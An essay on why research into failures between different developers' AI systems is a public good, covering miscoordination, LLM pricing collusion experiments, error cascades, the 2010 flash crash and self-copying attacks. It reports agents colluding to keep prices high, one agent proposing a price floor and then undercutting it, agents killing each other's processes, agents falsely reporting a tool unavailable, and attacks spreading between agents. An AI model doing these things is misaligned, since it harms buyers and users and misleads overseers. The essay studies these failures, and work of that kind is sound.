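# Research on failures between different firms' AI systems as a public good

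## What cross-developer failures are, and what makes a good public

Cross-developer failures are harms that arise when AI systems from different firms interact or make the same mistake at the same time. Testing any one system alone would miss them. Economists call a good public when one party can use it without leaving less for others and it is hard to stop others from using it. Research on cross-developer failures looks like such a good, because every firm and customer can use the findings, whoever paid for them. According to public economics, private firms will supply too little of such goods. If that prediction holds here, someone other than the developers has to pay for the research.

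Suppose two driverless cars from different manufacturers share a road when an ambulance comes up behind them. One pulls over to the right, as American rules require, and the other to the left, as Indian rules do, and together they block the ambulance. Each car did what its maker trained it to do, so a manufacturer that tested its own car alone, against its own rulebook, would find nothing wrong. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) simulated this case in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. They made two specialised versions of OpenAI's language model GPT-3.5 by training one further on each country's convention, then gave both versions written descriptions of traffic scenes. The pair failed in 31 of 40 trials, while unspecialised models failed in 2 of 40.

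The set-up is contrived, since one team played both manufacturers and cars following the two countries' different rules rarely share a road, so the numbers don't show how often such failures would happen in traffic. But the pattern has also occurred outside the laboratory. Hammond and colleagues describe a harmless case from 2011, in which two simple pricing bots on Amazon kept adjusting their prices in response to each other until both were offering a biology textbook for $24 million.

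### Agents, developers and deployers

An AI agent is a system that plans and takes actions toward a goal, usually through software tools, with little human direction. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes a cycle in which the agent plans a step, acts, observes the outcome and repeats. A language model plans the steps, and a surrounding program, the harness, turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back to it. The developer is the firm that trains the model. The deployer is the firm or person that puts the agent to work, often using a model someone else built. If a bank runs a customer-service agent on Anthropic's model Claude, the bank is the deployer and Anthropic is the developer.

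A cross-developer failure depends on how systems from two or more developers interact or coincide. When several agents, all from one developer, cause harm, the failure is within-firm.

Much of the literature is about boundaries between organisations, which are not always boundaries between developers. Reid and colleagues sort deployments by who governs the agents. One organisation may govern them all, several may share an environment under agreed rules, or the agents may meet on the open internet, where no central authority exists. They warn that once agents deal with each other across organisations, failures can emerge that "no single organisation's controls can reach". Yet all of those agents may run on one developer's model. In an Anthropic experiment called Project Deal, which the Brazilian magazine Exame describes in *Duas IAs podem fechar um acordo sozinhas?* (2026), 69 employees each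 had a Claude agent buy and sell for them in an internal marketplace. The agents closed 186 deals worth more than $4,000 in total. Agents on the stronger Claude Opus model closed about two more deals on average than those on the weaker Claude Haiku, and the employees did not always notice the difference. Although the employees had separate interests, Anthropic had developed all the agents' models and could measure the gap without outside help.

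### Telling the two kinds apart

A failure is cross-developer if the harm would disappear if all the agents came from one developer, or if that developer could not have found the failure alone. Otherwise it is a within-firm failure, even when it happens to turn up between two firms' agents.

A conflict among Anthropic's own agents is a clear within-firm case. The news site Machine reports in *Anthropic agents launch "turf wars" and get locked into "conflict loops"* (2026) that Anthropic gave several agents access to the same computer system and incompatible instructions to rewrite one Python program in different programming languages. At the start, none of the agents had information that the others existed. They were in open conflict within four hours of detecting one another, and they went on to kill each other's processes. Every agent belonged to Anthropic, which found the problem in its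 own experiment. The two cars, by contrast, are a cross-developer case, because a single manufacturer would have trained both on one convention and the ambulance would have got through.

The largest recent set of evidence on agents that act for different parties is harder to classify. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) recorded more than 2,500 runs over 488 scenarios, including legal work, customer service, security incidents and contract negotiations. Each agent had its own sealed software environment with private documents and credentials, and could reach the others only by message. The models came from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. No agent in any run went back to a source to check a factual claim that another agent had made. One agent reported that it had no web access because its browser tool was off, although it could have fetched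 pages by another route. Other agents tend to accept false reports of this kind, and nobody tries again.

Much of this is within-firm by the test above, despite the word "boundaries" in the title. The failure to check appeared with every model, so a developer could discover it by having its own agents work together. But the developer could not learn that way which false claims other firms' agents will send. Shekkizhar and colleagues conclude that a group of agents is only as reliable as its least reliable member, unless checking is built into the message protocol or the rules of the exchange. A careful developer's product therefore takes on errors from a careless developer's product, which makes this part of the problem cross-developer.

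The two questions can also have different answers for the same failure. For example, models from several firms might all misread the same kind of medical record. If one developer supplied every hospital, the harm would remain and might get worse. But no developer can learn from its own model alone that its rivals' models err on the same cases, so the failure counts as cross-developer. With pricing agents, a developer can run copies of its own agent against each other to see where prices settle, but it can't run this test with a rival's agent that it doesn't have.

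*Beyond Component Testing* (2026), a review of how to validate systems of AI agents, makes the claim, common in this literature, that tests of single agents cannot in general predict coordination failures. This is a reason to test agents in groups, but a developer can assemble a group from its own agents. The claim therefore doesn't establish how many of these failures appear only when agents from different developers interact.

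### The taxonomy of Hammond and colleagues

Most discussions of the subject start from the classification that Hammond and colleagues wrote for the Cooperative AI Foundation, a non-profit that works on cooperation among AI systems. They distinguish three ways a group of agents can fail, based on whether the agents share goals and whether people want them to cooperate.

Miscoordination happens when agents share a goal but choose incompatible actions, like the two cars. Conflict happens when agents' goals only partly overlap and they end up with an outcome that could have been better for some without being worse for anyone. Examples include wars, lawsuits and the exhaustion of a shared resource. Collusion is cooperation where people want competition, as when sellers' pricing agents keep prices high at customers' expense. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to decrease as AI systems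 get better at communicating and at modelling each other. They do not expect this of conflict and collusion, which arise from the agents' goals and may get worse as agents become more capable.

Beneath the three failure modes lie seven risk factors, which can bring about any of them:

- information asymmetries, where one agent has information that another lacks;
- network effects, where a small change in the agents or their connections changes how the whole group behaves;
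- selection pressures, where training or market competition favours undesirable behaviour;
- destabilising dynamics, where agents adapt to one another in feedback loops;
- commitment and trust, where agents cannot make credible promises, or can make credible threats;
- emergent agency, where a group has abilities or goals that none of its members has;
- multi-agent security, where a group offers attackers openings that a single system would not.

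Three kinds of failure matter most for the question of who should pay, and they sit at different levels of this scheme. Collusion is one of the failure modes, while cascades and correlated failures both come under network effects. In a cascade, which Hammond and colleagues call error propagation, one system's faulty output becomes another system's input. In a correlated failure, systems fail on the same cases because they are alike. The levels differ because collusion depends on what the agents are trying to achieve, whereas cascades and correlated failures can occur whatever the agents' goals are, even if nobody intends harm. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, gives the "flash crash" of 2010 as a precedent. Escalating interactions between high-frequency trading programs contributed to that market crash, which lasted 15 minutes.

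The taxonomy covers more than cross-developer failures. Hammond and colleagues exclude any risk that a single AI system could pose in essentially the same way, but they do not distinguish between systems from one developer and systems from several. They think shared goals, and so miscoordination, will arise most often where one party deploys many agents for a single task. Such a party may well buy all its agents from one developer. Much of the taxonomy was also a forecast when it appeared. In February 2025 the Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report*, a short announcement of the taxonomy, acknowledged that most of these dynamics had not yet emerged.

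### Rivalry, excludability and free riding

A good is public if it is neither rivalrous nor excludable. It is rivalrous if one party's use leaves less for others, and excludable if its owner can keep others from using it. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, a paper by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues at Oxford and elsewhere, sets out the four combinations of these properties with examples from international affairs. The table adds examples from AI research where there are obvious ones.

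| | Rivalrous | Non-rivalrous |
|---|---|---|
| **Excludable** | Private good: an oil reserve; computing power and researchers' time | Club good: a satellite network; test results that only members of a group may see |
| **Non-excludable** | Common good: fish in the ocean | Public good: a stable climate; a published finding about how agents fail |

Blomquist and colleagues point out that AI safety research in general uses computing power, funding and skilled people, which are scarce and easy to withhold, to produce knowledge that spreads. The inputs belong in the top left of the table, and the knowledge belongs near the bottom right.

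Firms have two reasons to supply too little of a public good. One is the externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it. The patient in the ambulance bought neither car, so the patient's loss appears in neither manufacturer's accounts. The other is free riding, using a good without helping to pay for it. Even a developer that would gain from understanding these failures can wait for a competitor to do the research and then read the results, and if every developer waits, the research doesn't get done. The risk itself is a public bad, the opposite of a public good, and people bear it whether or not they helped to create it.

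### Knowledge and safeguards

Research of this kind aims at two goods, which differ in who has to pay for them. One is knowledge, such as which designs of pricing agent settle on high prices, or which errors spread from one firm's agents to another's. Shekkizhar and colleagues put the logs of their runs online, where one developer can study them without leaving any less for the next. Knowledge is excludable as long as a firm keeps it secret, and publishing it makes it a public good. Blomquist and colleagues think that even secrets of this sort tend to leak, and they expect advances in safety to influence practice across the field in time, regardless of intellectual property rules.

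The other good is the protection people get when firms act on the knowledge. A developer might train its agents to check a counterpart's claims against the source, or several firms might adopt a message protocol that does this checking. The developer's own customers get a better product, but everyone else whose agents deal with that product also benefits, including rivals' customers, and the developer cannot charge them for it.

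An outside funder can pay for the knowledge once, for everybody, but each developer has to use its own engineers' time to build the safeguards into its own systems. The findings protect nobody if no developer acts on them. Blomquist and colleagues also point out that safety work often advances AI's general abilities, which gives firms and governments a motive to keep it to themselves. Research on how agents coordinate could be an example, because agents that are better at coordinating may also be better at colluding.

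### How this differs from the race on safety

A better-known argument also concludes that AI developers will invest too little in safety. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) consider several firms in a race where coming first earns more than coming second. If one firm cuts back on testing to move faster, its expected place improves and its rivals' worsen, so the rivals cut back too. The firms end up in much the same positions as before but with riskier products, and all of them would have preferred that nobody cut back. The argument holds only if being first is a real advantage, and Askell and colleagues concede that late entrants to a market sometimes do better.

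In that story, each firm skimps on its own product and is responsible for the failure that results. Customers can stop buying, victims can sue, and regulators know which company to act against. Askell and colleagues argue that drug companies, which also have reason to hurry, do not race to the bottom because regulation, liability and the market have put much more of the cost of failure back on the company that caused it. The same remedy is available for AI in principle.

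No single firm is responsible for the blocked ambulance in this way. Each manufacturer can show that its car behaved as designed, and a court that blamed one of them for its choice of convention would have to pick almost at random. Ending the race between developers would give each one more time for testing, but a developer still could not find in its own laboratory a failure that appears only when another firm's system is present. The two problems do overlap in some cases. Askell and colleagues mention harms so diffuse, such as a decline in trust in online sources, that it is hard to hold any one company liable.

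### The argument in five premises

The case for funding this research from outside the industry rests on five claims. Any one of them could be false even if the others are true, and that would weaken or change the case.

1. Some serious failures arise only between developers' systems. If developers could reproduce nearly all of them with their own agents, ordinary in-house testing would be enough.

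2. A developer that pays to understand these failures keeps a small part of the benefit. The claim depends on how the market is divided. Blomquist and colleagues borrow from the economist Mancur Olson the idea of a "privileged group", whose members gain so much from a public good that they will provide it whatever others do. A sufficiently dominant developer might be in that position.

3. Reputation, regulation and product value do not make up the difference. A firm might still do the research because its customers want agents that deal safely with other firms' agents, because a regulator demands it, or because its staff care. Askell and colleagues treat firms as purely profit-driven only to see how bad things could get, and do not find the assumption plausible.

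4. Developers cannot easily pool the cost. Competitors do sometimes cooperate. Askell and colleagues name five conditions that help: trust, large gains from working together, little to lose if the others do not reciprocate, little to gain from cheating, and heavy losses for all if everyone cheats.

5. Some outside party can pay and get the work done well. That firms undersupply the research does not establish that a government or a foundation would do better. The funder needs money, researchers who can choose the right questions, and access to systems that belong to competing firms.

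## Collusion between AI systems of competing firms

Markets are the easiest place to test the premise that some serious failures arise only between different developers' systems, because researchers can measure the harm as a price. When competing shops let software set their prices, the programs can end up charging well above the competitive level without being told to and without exchanging messages. Economists call this tacit collusion, as opposed to explicit collusion, in which sellers make an agreement. Most of the evidence comes from markets where every seller runs the same program, so whether the premise holds depends on what happens when the programs come from different developers.

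### How prices stay high without an agreement

Suppose two sellers offer identical goods and set their prices each round. All buyers go to the cheaper seller, or split evenly if the prices are equal. A monopolist would make a profit of 100 per round, so two sellers who both charge the monopoly price make 50 each. A seller who charges one cent less takes the whole market and makes almost 100. If there is only one round, undercutting is always more profitable, and the sellers undercut each other until the price equals the cost.

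Repetition changes this, because the other seller can respond. Suppose each seller charges the high price as long as the other does, and sells at cost forever after the other has cut. Let δ stand for what one dollar of profit in the next round is worth now. Keeping the high price is then worth

50 + 50δ + 50δ² + … = 50 / (1 − δ),

while undercutting is worth 100 now and nothing afterwards. Keeping the high price is at least as good if 50 / (1 − δ) ≥ 100, which means δ ≥ ½. So high prices can last if both sellers value the next round at half or more of the present one. The threat is credible, because a seller whose rival sells at cost can do no better than sell at cost too.

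A temporary punishment can also sustain collusion. If the sellers return to the high price after two rounds at cost, undercutting gains 50 now and loses 50 in each of the next two rounds. Collusion then holds if δ + δ² ≥ 1, which requires a δ of at least about 0.62. Collusion is harder to sustain with more sellers, since each gets a smaller share of the profit from the high price. With n sellers, δ has to be at least 1 − 1/n if the punishment is permanent, which is 0.8 for five.

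Software easily meets these thresholds. Petrol prices can change several times a day, as Harrington (2024) notes, and this evening's profit is worth almost as much as this morning's. Sellers will find it harder to notice each other's price cuts and to arrive at the same high price without talking. The calculation doesn't predict that they will reach that price, because selling at cost in every round is also stable. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, point out that the theory of repeated games establishes which outcomes can last but not which one a given program will reach. Experiments are needed to find that out.

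### Learning algorithms and petrol stations

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, ran the experiment that most later work builds on. The sellers were programs that used Q-learning, which estimates through trial and error how much profit each action brings in the long run. The programs consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. They punished price cuts for a limited time, then gradually returned to the high price. The same happened when sellers had different costs or demand and when the number of sellers changed. Critics doubted that firms would use such programs, because they need long and costly training and competitors can exploit them.

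Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) also found evidence in a real market, German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They didn't know which stations had adopted it, so they looked for abrupt changes in each station's pricing pattern. A station might also adopt software because its market is changing, so they used adoption decisions at the brand's headquarters to isolate the software's effect. Margins didn't rise at stations without a local competitor. In markets with two stations, margins stayed the same if only one adopted the software. If both did, margins rose by 28%, according to the working-paper version of the study. Better demand forecasting should have helped a lone station too, so the pattern suggests that the increase comes from the programs' interaction.

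The German petrol study does not establish that the programs came from different developers. According to Harrington, many German stations adopted software from one supplier, a2i Systems, so two competing stations may well have run the same product. Clark and Ershov, who both worked on the petrol study, discuss collusion among the software's adopters, or "spokes", in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2023). A supplier that serves both stations could find such collusion by running its program against a copy of itself.

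### Language models as sellers

Language models need no training period for a new market, which removes one reason to doubt that AI systems would collude. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two sellers, both running on OpenAI's GPT-4, set prices for 300 rounds. They instructed each agent to maximise its firm's long-run profit and did not mention collusion, retaliation or price wars. Each agent could see all prices from the last 100 rounds and its own sales and profits, and it wrote notes to itself for the next round. They did not tell it how demand depends on price or that its competitor was a program.

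Fish and colleagues tested two wordings of the instructions in 21 runs each, and both led to prices above the competitive level. The wording that repeated the importance of long-run profit led to profits close to a monopolist's. The other, which mentioned that a lower price usually sells more, led to lower prices than the first. When the experimenters replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, the agent set substantially higher prices. The agents also responded to a rival's price cut by lowering their own prices over several rounds, and this response weakened over time, much as in the repeated-pricing model.

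According to the model, telling the agents that profit now is better than profit later should have weakened collusion, but the average price only fell from 1.689 to 1.685. The agents also wrote about price wars more often, perhaps because the instruction drew their attention to the future. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the main experiment with the newer GPT-5.2. The average price was 1.79, compared with 1.47 under competition and 1.92 under monopoly.

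Whether agents collude also depends on how the deployer sets up the model. Bichler and colleagues used the market from the calculation above, in which the cheaper seller gets everything. Conventional learning programs mostly ended up selling near cost. Language-model agents that saw the raw price history and set a new price every round could keep prices well above cost. When the agents saw summaries of past results and chose a range of prices, with a probability for each, every 25 rounds, prices moved toward the competitive level. A developer therefore can't tell from its model alone whether its customers' agents will collude.

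### Markets that mix developers' models

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) tests the cross-developer claim most directly. Four sellers competed for 200 rounds without communicating, using cheap models from Google (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and DeepSeek. In some combinations all four sellers used the same model, in others two sellers used one model and two used another, and in one each seller used a different model. Lee ran each combination 20 times. The collusion index scales the sellers' profits over the last 50 rounds so that 0 is the competitive profit and 1 is the monopoly profit. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price 2.05.

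| Sellers in the market | Collusion index | Average price | Runs in which prices settled (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 |
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.35 | 2.06 | 1 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 |
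| Claude and GPT | −0.04 | 1.55 | 3 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | −0.11 | 1.55 | 2 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 |

Collusion can survive when the models differ, but it depends on which models are in the market. Gemini and Claude colluded more when they shared a market than either did in a single-model market. In the market with all four models, collusion nearly disappeared. The mixed markets had an average index of 0.31 and the single-model markets 0.40, a difference that could easily be chance. The GPT market's negative index came from overpricing rather than competition. Prices there drifted so far above the monopoly level that buyers stopped buying, and both sellers and buyers lost.

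Prices stayed high because the agents stopped reacting to each other, and punishment explains little of this. Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50, so prices in markets with Gemini usually started falling from a higher level. They fell during the first 30 rounds, and after that the sellers nearly stopped changing them. When a rival had just undercut it, a Gemini seller cut its own price only 22% of the time, and a Claude seller 18%.

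The individual numbers are tentative. Lee used one set of instructions and each developer's cheapest model. Under Lee's main test, none of the differences between a mixed market and its single-model counterparts is statistically significant after correcting for seven comparisons, although the difference for the four-model market is barely significant under another test.

In other experiments too, mixing models did not reliably prevent collusion. In *Institutional AI* (2026), Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues had pairs of firms choose how much of several goods to produce, a setting where firms can collude by dividing the goods between them. Half of the six pairings combined models from different developers, and according to Lee those pairs colluded about as much as pairs using the same model. Across all pairings, half of the runs ended in severe collusion. The results of an earlier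 experiment, *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), are harder to interpret. A mix of GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet sellers earned the highest total profit of the groups compared, yet prices settled just below the competitive level.

Agents that can communicate may try to collude explicitly. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that the testing company Andon Labs had Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 run competing vending machines for a simulated year and email each other under pseudonyms. The agents paid $1.50 for each drink, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. After the others agreed, GPT-5.6 Sol lowered its own price to $2.14, according to the blogger Reece (2026), who cites TechCrunch. The agreement between three developers' models did not prevent the kind of undercutting seen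 in the two-seller example.

By the test set out earlier, much of the collusion in Lee's markets is within-firm. Anthropic and Google could each have found it by letting copies of their own model compete. But a developer can't predict how its model will behave in a mixed market from copies of that model alone. DeepSeek would have seen an index of 0.24 with only copies, whereas its model's sellers reached 0.87 when they shared a market with Gemini. The evidence therefore supports a weaker claim than the premise. Collusion can occur without mixing developers' models, but mixing them changes how much collusion there is and who profits from it.

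Developers can test whether their models are able to collude with rivals' models. Lee called all four models through their public interfaces. At the list prices and reply lengths Lee reports, the models' output in the main experiment cost less than $40, excluding the charge for input text. But an outsider can't buy the instructions and set-ups that rivals' customers use, and experiments by Fish and colleagues and by Bichler and colleagues show that these make a large difference. A laboratory test can therefore establish that two models are able to collude, but not how often their users' agents do.

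### How far the laboratory results carry

Sceptics object that laboratory markets are too simple, with few sellers who are nearly identical. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this by making sellers less alike, using the open model DeepSeek-R1. Two patient sellers kept prices 22% above the competitive level. This gap fell to 10% when one of them mainly pursued immediate profit, and to 7% when one had less access to data on its competitor's past prices. It was only 2% to 8% when a language model competed with a Q-learning program. The gap was 36% with three sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five.

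These results are evidence against collusion in large, varied markets, but weaker evidence against collusion between different developers' systems. The language models in these comparisons were all versions of DeepSeek-R1. When Keppo and colleagues paired a larger version with a smaller one, prices stayed 21% above the competitive level, with the larger model leading and the smaller one following. In Lee's experiment, Claude and Gemini colluded even with four sellers. The number of sellers needed to break up collusion seems to depend on the model.

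New sellers are a more serious difficulty, because high prices attract them and they can undercut everyone. Fish and colleagues, Keppo and colleagues, and Lee all kept the number of sellers fixed during a run, so their experiments can't show whether collusion would survive new competition. The increase at German petrol stations is partial evidence that it can, since it occurred in a real market, but opening a petrol station takes land and time. The laboratory results are much weaker evidence about online retail, where a new seller can appear within a day.

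*Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a survey, adds that agents in real markets often lack the information to work out an equilibrium, a set of prices at which no seller would gain by changing only its own price. But the agents in the experiments by Lee and by Fish and colleagues weren't given the demand function either, and many still reached high prices.

Some economists also doubt that high prices are evidence of collusion. *The Illusion of Collusion* (2024) shows that textbook programs for price experiments can drift to high prices without a punishment strategy, and that this is more likely when sellers change their prices at the same time. Keppo and colleagues reply that buyers pay the higher price whatever process produced it. They are right about the harm, but the remedy still depends on the cause. Hiding competitors' prices would make punishment harder, but it might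 not affect agents that settle early and then stop reacting, as Gemini and Claude did.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues conclude in an article on antitrust policy that the risk is real but that its seriousness is hard to assess. The petrol data make this conclusion look too cautious for local markets with two or three sellers, though it still seems fair for most other markets.

### Who loses from high prices

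Collusion hurts buyers and usually benefits the firms that deploy the models. Buyers in Lee's market of Gemini and Claude sellers did no better than they would have under a monopoly, and buyers in the all-Gemini market did worse. Four Claude sellers together made a profit of 0.71 per round, compared with 0.33 under competition. The developer earns its fee for the use of the model either way, so it has little reason to look for a flaw that makes its customers more money. Training the model to compete harder might reduce those customers' profits, so the developer could even have an incentive not to do this research.

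Developers do have reasons to study some of what Lee found. In the mixed markets, the sellers that kept prices high did not profit most. Gemini sellers charged 1.85 on average when they shared a market with DeepSeek sellers, who charged 1.79. That six-cent difference shifted profit from the Gemini sellers to the DeepSeek sellers, and the amount was more than a quarter of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit. Google might want to fix that, but the obvious fix is to price just below DeepSeek, which does little for buyers if both prices stay high. OpenAI has a better reason to study the results, since GPT sellers earned less than every partner. Stopping the upward drift of prices in the all-GPT market would also help buyers, but only until the price reached the monopoly level. In both cases, the developer wants its customers to profit, and buyers benefit only if their interests coincide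 with the sellers'.

Developers also have reasons to want to prevent collusion. Buyers may be their customers too, especially once they use AI agents to shop, and headlines about price-fixing models are bad publicity. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all supported the research by Fish and colleagues, so they haven't tried to keep outsiders from studying the subject.

A deployer may not be able to make its agent compete just by telling it to. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues put a written ban on collusion into the agents' instructions and found no reliable improvement. A system outside the agents that monitored the market and imposed penalties cut severe collusion from 50% of runs to 5.6%. However, Keppo and colleagues found that agents running on GPT-5-mini did respond to instructions to avoid collusion, so whether a ban works may depend on the model or the market.

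### Competition law

The law could give someone a reason to investigate, but so far it applies mainly to the firms that use pricing software. American antitrust law prohibits agreements between competitors, so the distinction between explicit and tacit collusion is critical, according to SCOCAblog's *The Limits of Competition Regulation in an AI Driven Market*. An email proposing a minimum price, like the one in the vending-machine test, would be evidence of an agreement if a human manager sent it. Two programs that only watch each other's prices leave no such evidence. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* stated in January 2025 that collusion without communication was not illegal under the prevailing legal theory. In Europe, the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act did not address algorithmic collusion as of April 2025, according to *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic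 Collusion*. The Preventing Algorithmic Collusion Act of 2024, a US Senate bill, relied largely on transparency.

Suppliers of pricing software can face legal action. In 2024 the US Department of Justice sued RealPage, alleging that its software let landlords share confidential information and align their rents. San Francisco went further and banned the use of algorithms to set rents. But the case against RealPage rested on competitors' pooled data, so a developer that only rents out a general-purpose model and passes no data between its customers is in a different position.

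The Department of Justice has since put the responsibility on the firms that use these tools. In a May 2026 speech quoted by Fish and colleagues, Daniel Glad, a senior criminal enforcement official, warned companies that "'The model did it' is not compliance." A company that takes the warning seriously needs to know how its pricing agent behaves when it interacts with competitors' agents. It can test this itself or demand the answer from the developer. If enough customers demand it, the developer will have a commercial reason to do the research.

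## Errors that spread between systems, and systems that fail alike

Collusion usually profits the sellers, but cascades and correlated failures can harm everyone involved, including the firms whose systems fail. In a cascade, an error spreads through contact between systems. For example, a hotel's booking agent might give a traveller's agent the wrong date, and the traveller's agent might then book a flight for that date. Cutting the connection between the agents would stop the error from spreading, but it wouldn't prevent correlated failures, which can happen without any contact between systems.

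### How far an error travels

Epidemiologists describe the spread of a disease by its reproduction number R, the average number of people one infected person infects. For an error spreading among AI agents, R is the number of other agents a mistaken agent deals with, multiplied by the chance that each accepts the error.

Suppose every agent deals with 5 others, each of which has a 25% chance of accepting an error from it. Then R, the average number of agents that each mistaken agent misleads, is 5 × 0.25 = 1.25, and the error grows. A hundred mistaken agents mislead about 125 others, who mislead about 156 more, and the tenth round adds about 930. If R is below 1, each round is smaller than the last and the spread dies out.

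Now suppose that one developer supplies 40% of the agents and trains them to check the claims they receive, which cuts their chance of accepting the error to 10%. The average chance falls to 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 25% = 19%, and R falls to 0.95. The error then dies out among all the agents, even though the other developers have changed nothing. The tenth round now adds about 60 mistaken agents instead of 930. In that round, the training prevents the error in about 360 of the developer's own agents and about 510 of the others.

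A small developer can't bring R below 1 alone. In the example, a third of all agents would need checks just to bring R down to 1. A developer with 5% of the agents would lower R only to 1.21, so its own agents would make fewer mistakes but the number of errors around them would keep growing. Once a large developer has pushed R below 1, the others have less reason to pay for checks of their own.

The calculation assumes that any agent is equally likely to deal with any other. Real contacts may cluster, for example if firms in one industry favour the same developer. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which treats the spread of unwanted behaviour among agents as an epidemic, allows for this with a separate number for each pair of model families. In the example, the same method gives an R of about 1.05 if half of every agent's contacts are within its own group (the cautious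 developer's agents or everyone else's) and the other half are random. The error then grows again, because the developer's caution protects outsiders only as far as they deal with its agents.

Some agents also have many more contacts than others. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) models errors among cooperating agents and finds that an error grows if βρ(A) is larger than δ, where β measures how readily agents accept errors and δ how quickly they recover from them. The term ρ(A) depends on the network's connections. It equals 5 if every agent has five contacts, but a few well-connected agents can push it far above the average number of contacts. In simulations and experiments, errors quickly reached most agents in networks that were densely connected or had a central hub, and accumulated more slowly in decentralised ones. Checking the hub's output may therefore do more good than checking many agents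 at the edge, whichever developer supplied them.

### The flash crash of 2010

The 2010 flash crash is a well-documented cascade between different firms' automated systems, though it happened long before language models. On 6 May 2010, the main US share indexes fell by more than 5% in five minutes, then regained almost all of the loss within minutes. Staff of the regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed the events in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

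Investors were already nervous about Greek debt that afternoon. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. High-frequency trading programs at other firms probably bought the first contracts, then tried to sell them, and ended up passing them back and forth among themselves. In one 14-second period, they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings.

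This trading raised the volume, which made the selling program sell faster. If volume rises from 10,000 contracts a minute to 20,000, a program set to sell 9% of volume doubles its sales from 900 a minute to 1,800, even if nobody wants to hold more contracts. The sale took 20 minutes, whereas an earlier one by the same company had taken more than five hours to sell 75,000 contracts.

The fall then spread to the stock market. CFTC chairman Gensler (2010) explained in *Testimony of Chairman Gary Gensler* that traders who profit from price differences between markets bought the cheap futures and sold the corresponding shares. At 2:45:28, a safeguard at the futures exchange stopped trading for five seconds, and prices there began to recover. But many firms' share-trading programs had paused in response to the sudden drop, which left few buyers for individual shares. Some shares traded for a penny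 and others for $100,000. SEC chairman Schapiro (2010) reported in *Testimony on U.S. Equity Market Structure* that 326 securities fell by more than 60% and that the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

The crash had elements of both kinds of failure. The selling program and the high-frequency traders intensified each other's trading in a cascade. The pauses were closer to a correlated failure, because many firms had built similar safety rules that took effect at the same moment.

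CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010), in *Crash Cart*, concluded that there was "no one culprit", which supports the premise that some serious failures arise only between firms' systems. A test of the selling program alone would have shown it selling 9% of the volume, as intended. But someone could have noticed that it lacked a price limit without access to any rival's software, and the CFTC and SEC put this flaw among their main lessons. It is unclear whether the developer was at fault. According to a New York Times summary quoted in the blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010), Barclays Capital supplied the program and the fund company, Waddell & Reed, chose the settings.

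Investigators needed records from the whole market to find out what had happened. Gensler testified that CFTC staff reviewed more than 14 million order messages for a single futures contract on that day. A trading firm would not normally have its rivals' orders. The remedy was also market-wide. Within weeks, exchanges began halting trading in any large company's shares if the price moved 10% in five minutes, which protects traders whether or not their own software is well designed.

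### Experiments with language-model agents

An experiment by Hammond and colleagues shows how errors build up along a chain. They took 100 BuzzFeed news articles and had GPT-4 write ten factual questions about each. GPT-3.5 then repeatedly rewrote each article in different styles and answered the questions after each rewrite. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite, a loss of roughly 6% of the remaining correct answers at each step. Both models came from OpenAI, which could have run the same test itself. The experiment did not test whether a chain of different developers' models would lose more or less accuracy.

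Malicious instructions can spread faster than accidental errors, because an attacker can design them to make each agent pass them on. Hammond and colleagues cite an experiment with up to a million agents in which one manipulated image could compromise the whole network. The number of steps this took grew only logarithmically with the number of agents, so each doubling added roughly the same number of steps.

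*AgentWorm* (2026) measured how often a self-copying attack succeeded against agents running on different models, then projected its spread through a large network. The attack succeeded 84% of the time against MiniMax-M2.5, the most compliant model the paper discusses. With five contacts per cycle, R would be 5 × 0.84 = 4.2, and the attack would come close to its maximum reach within seven or eight cycles.

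This is a projection rather than an observed outbreak. It assumes the five contacts, and that people or software clean up 5% of the infected agents per cycle. It also applies one model's success rate to every agent, so it can't predict what happens in a population of agents from different developers. By its formula, clean-up would have to reach about 81% per cycle to stop the attack, so faster repair alone would hardly be enough for agents this compliant.

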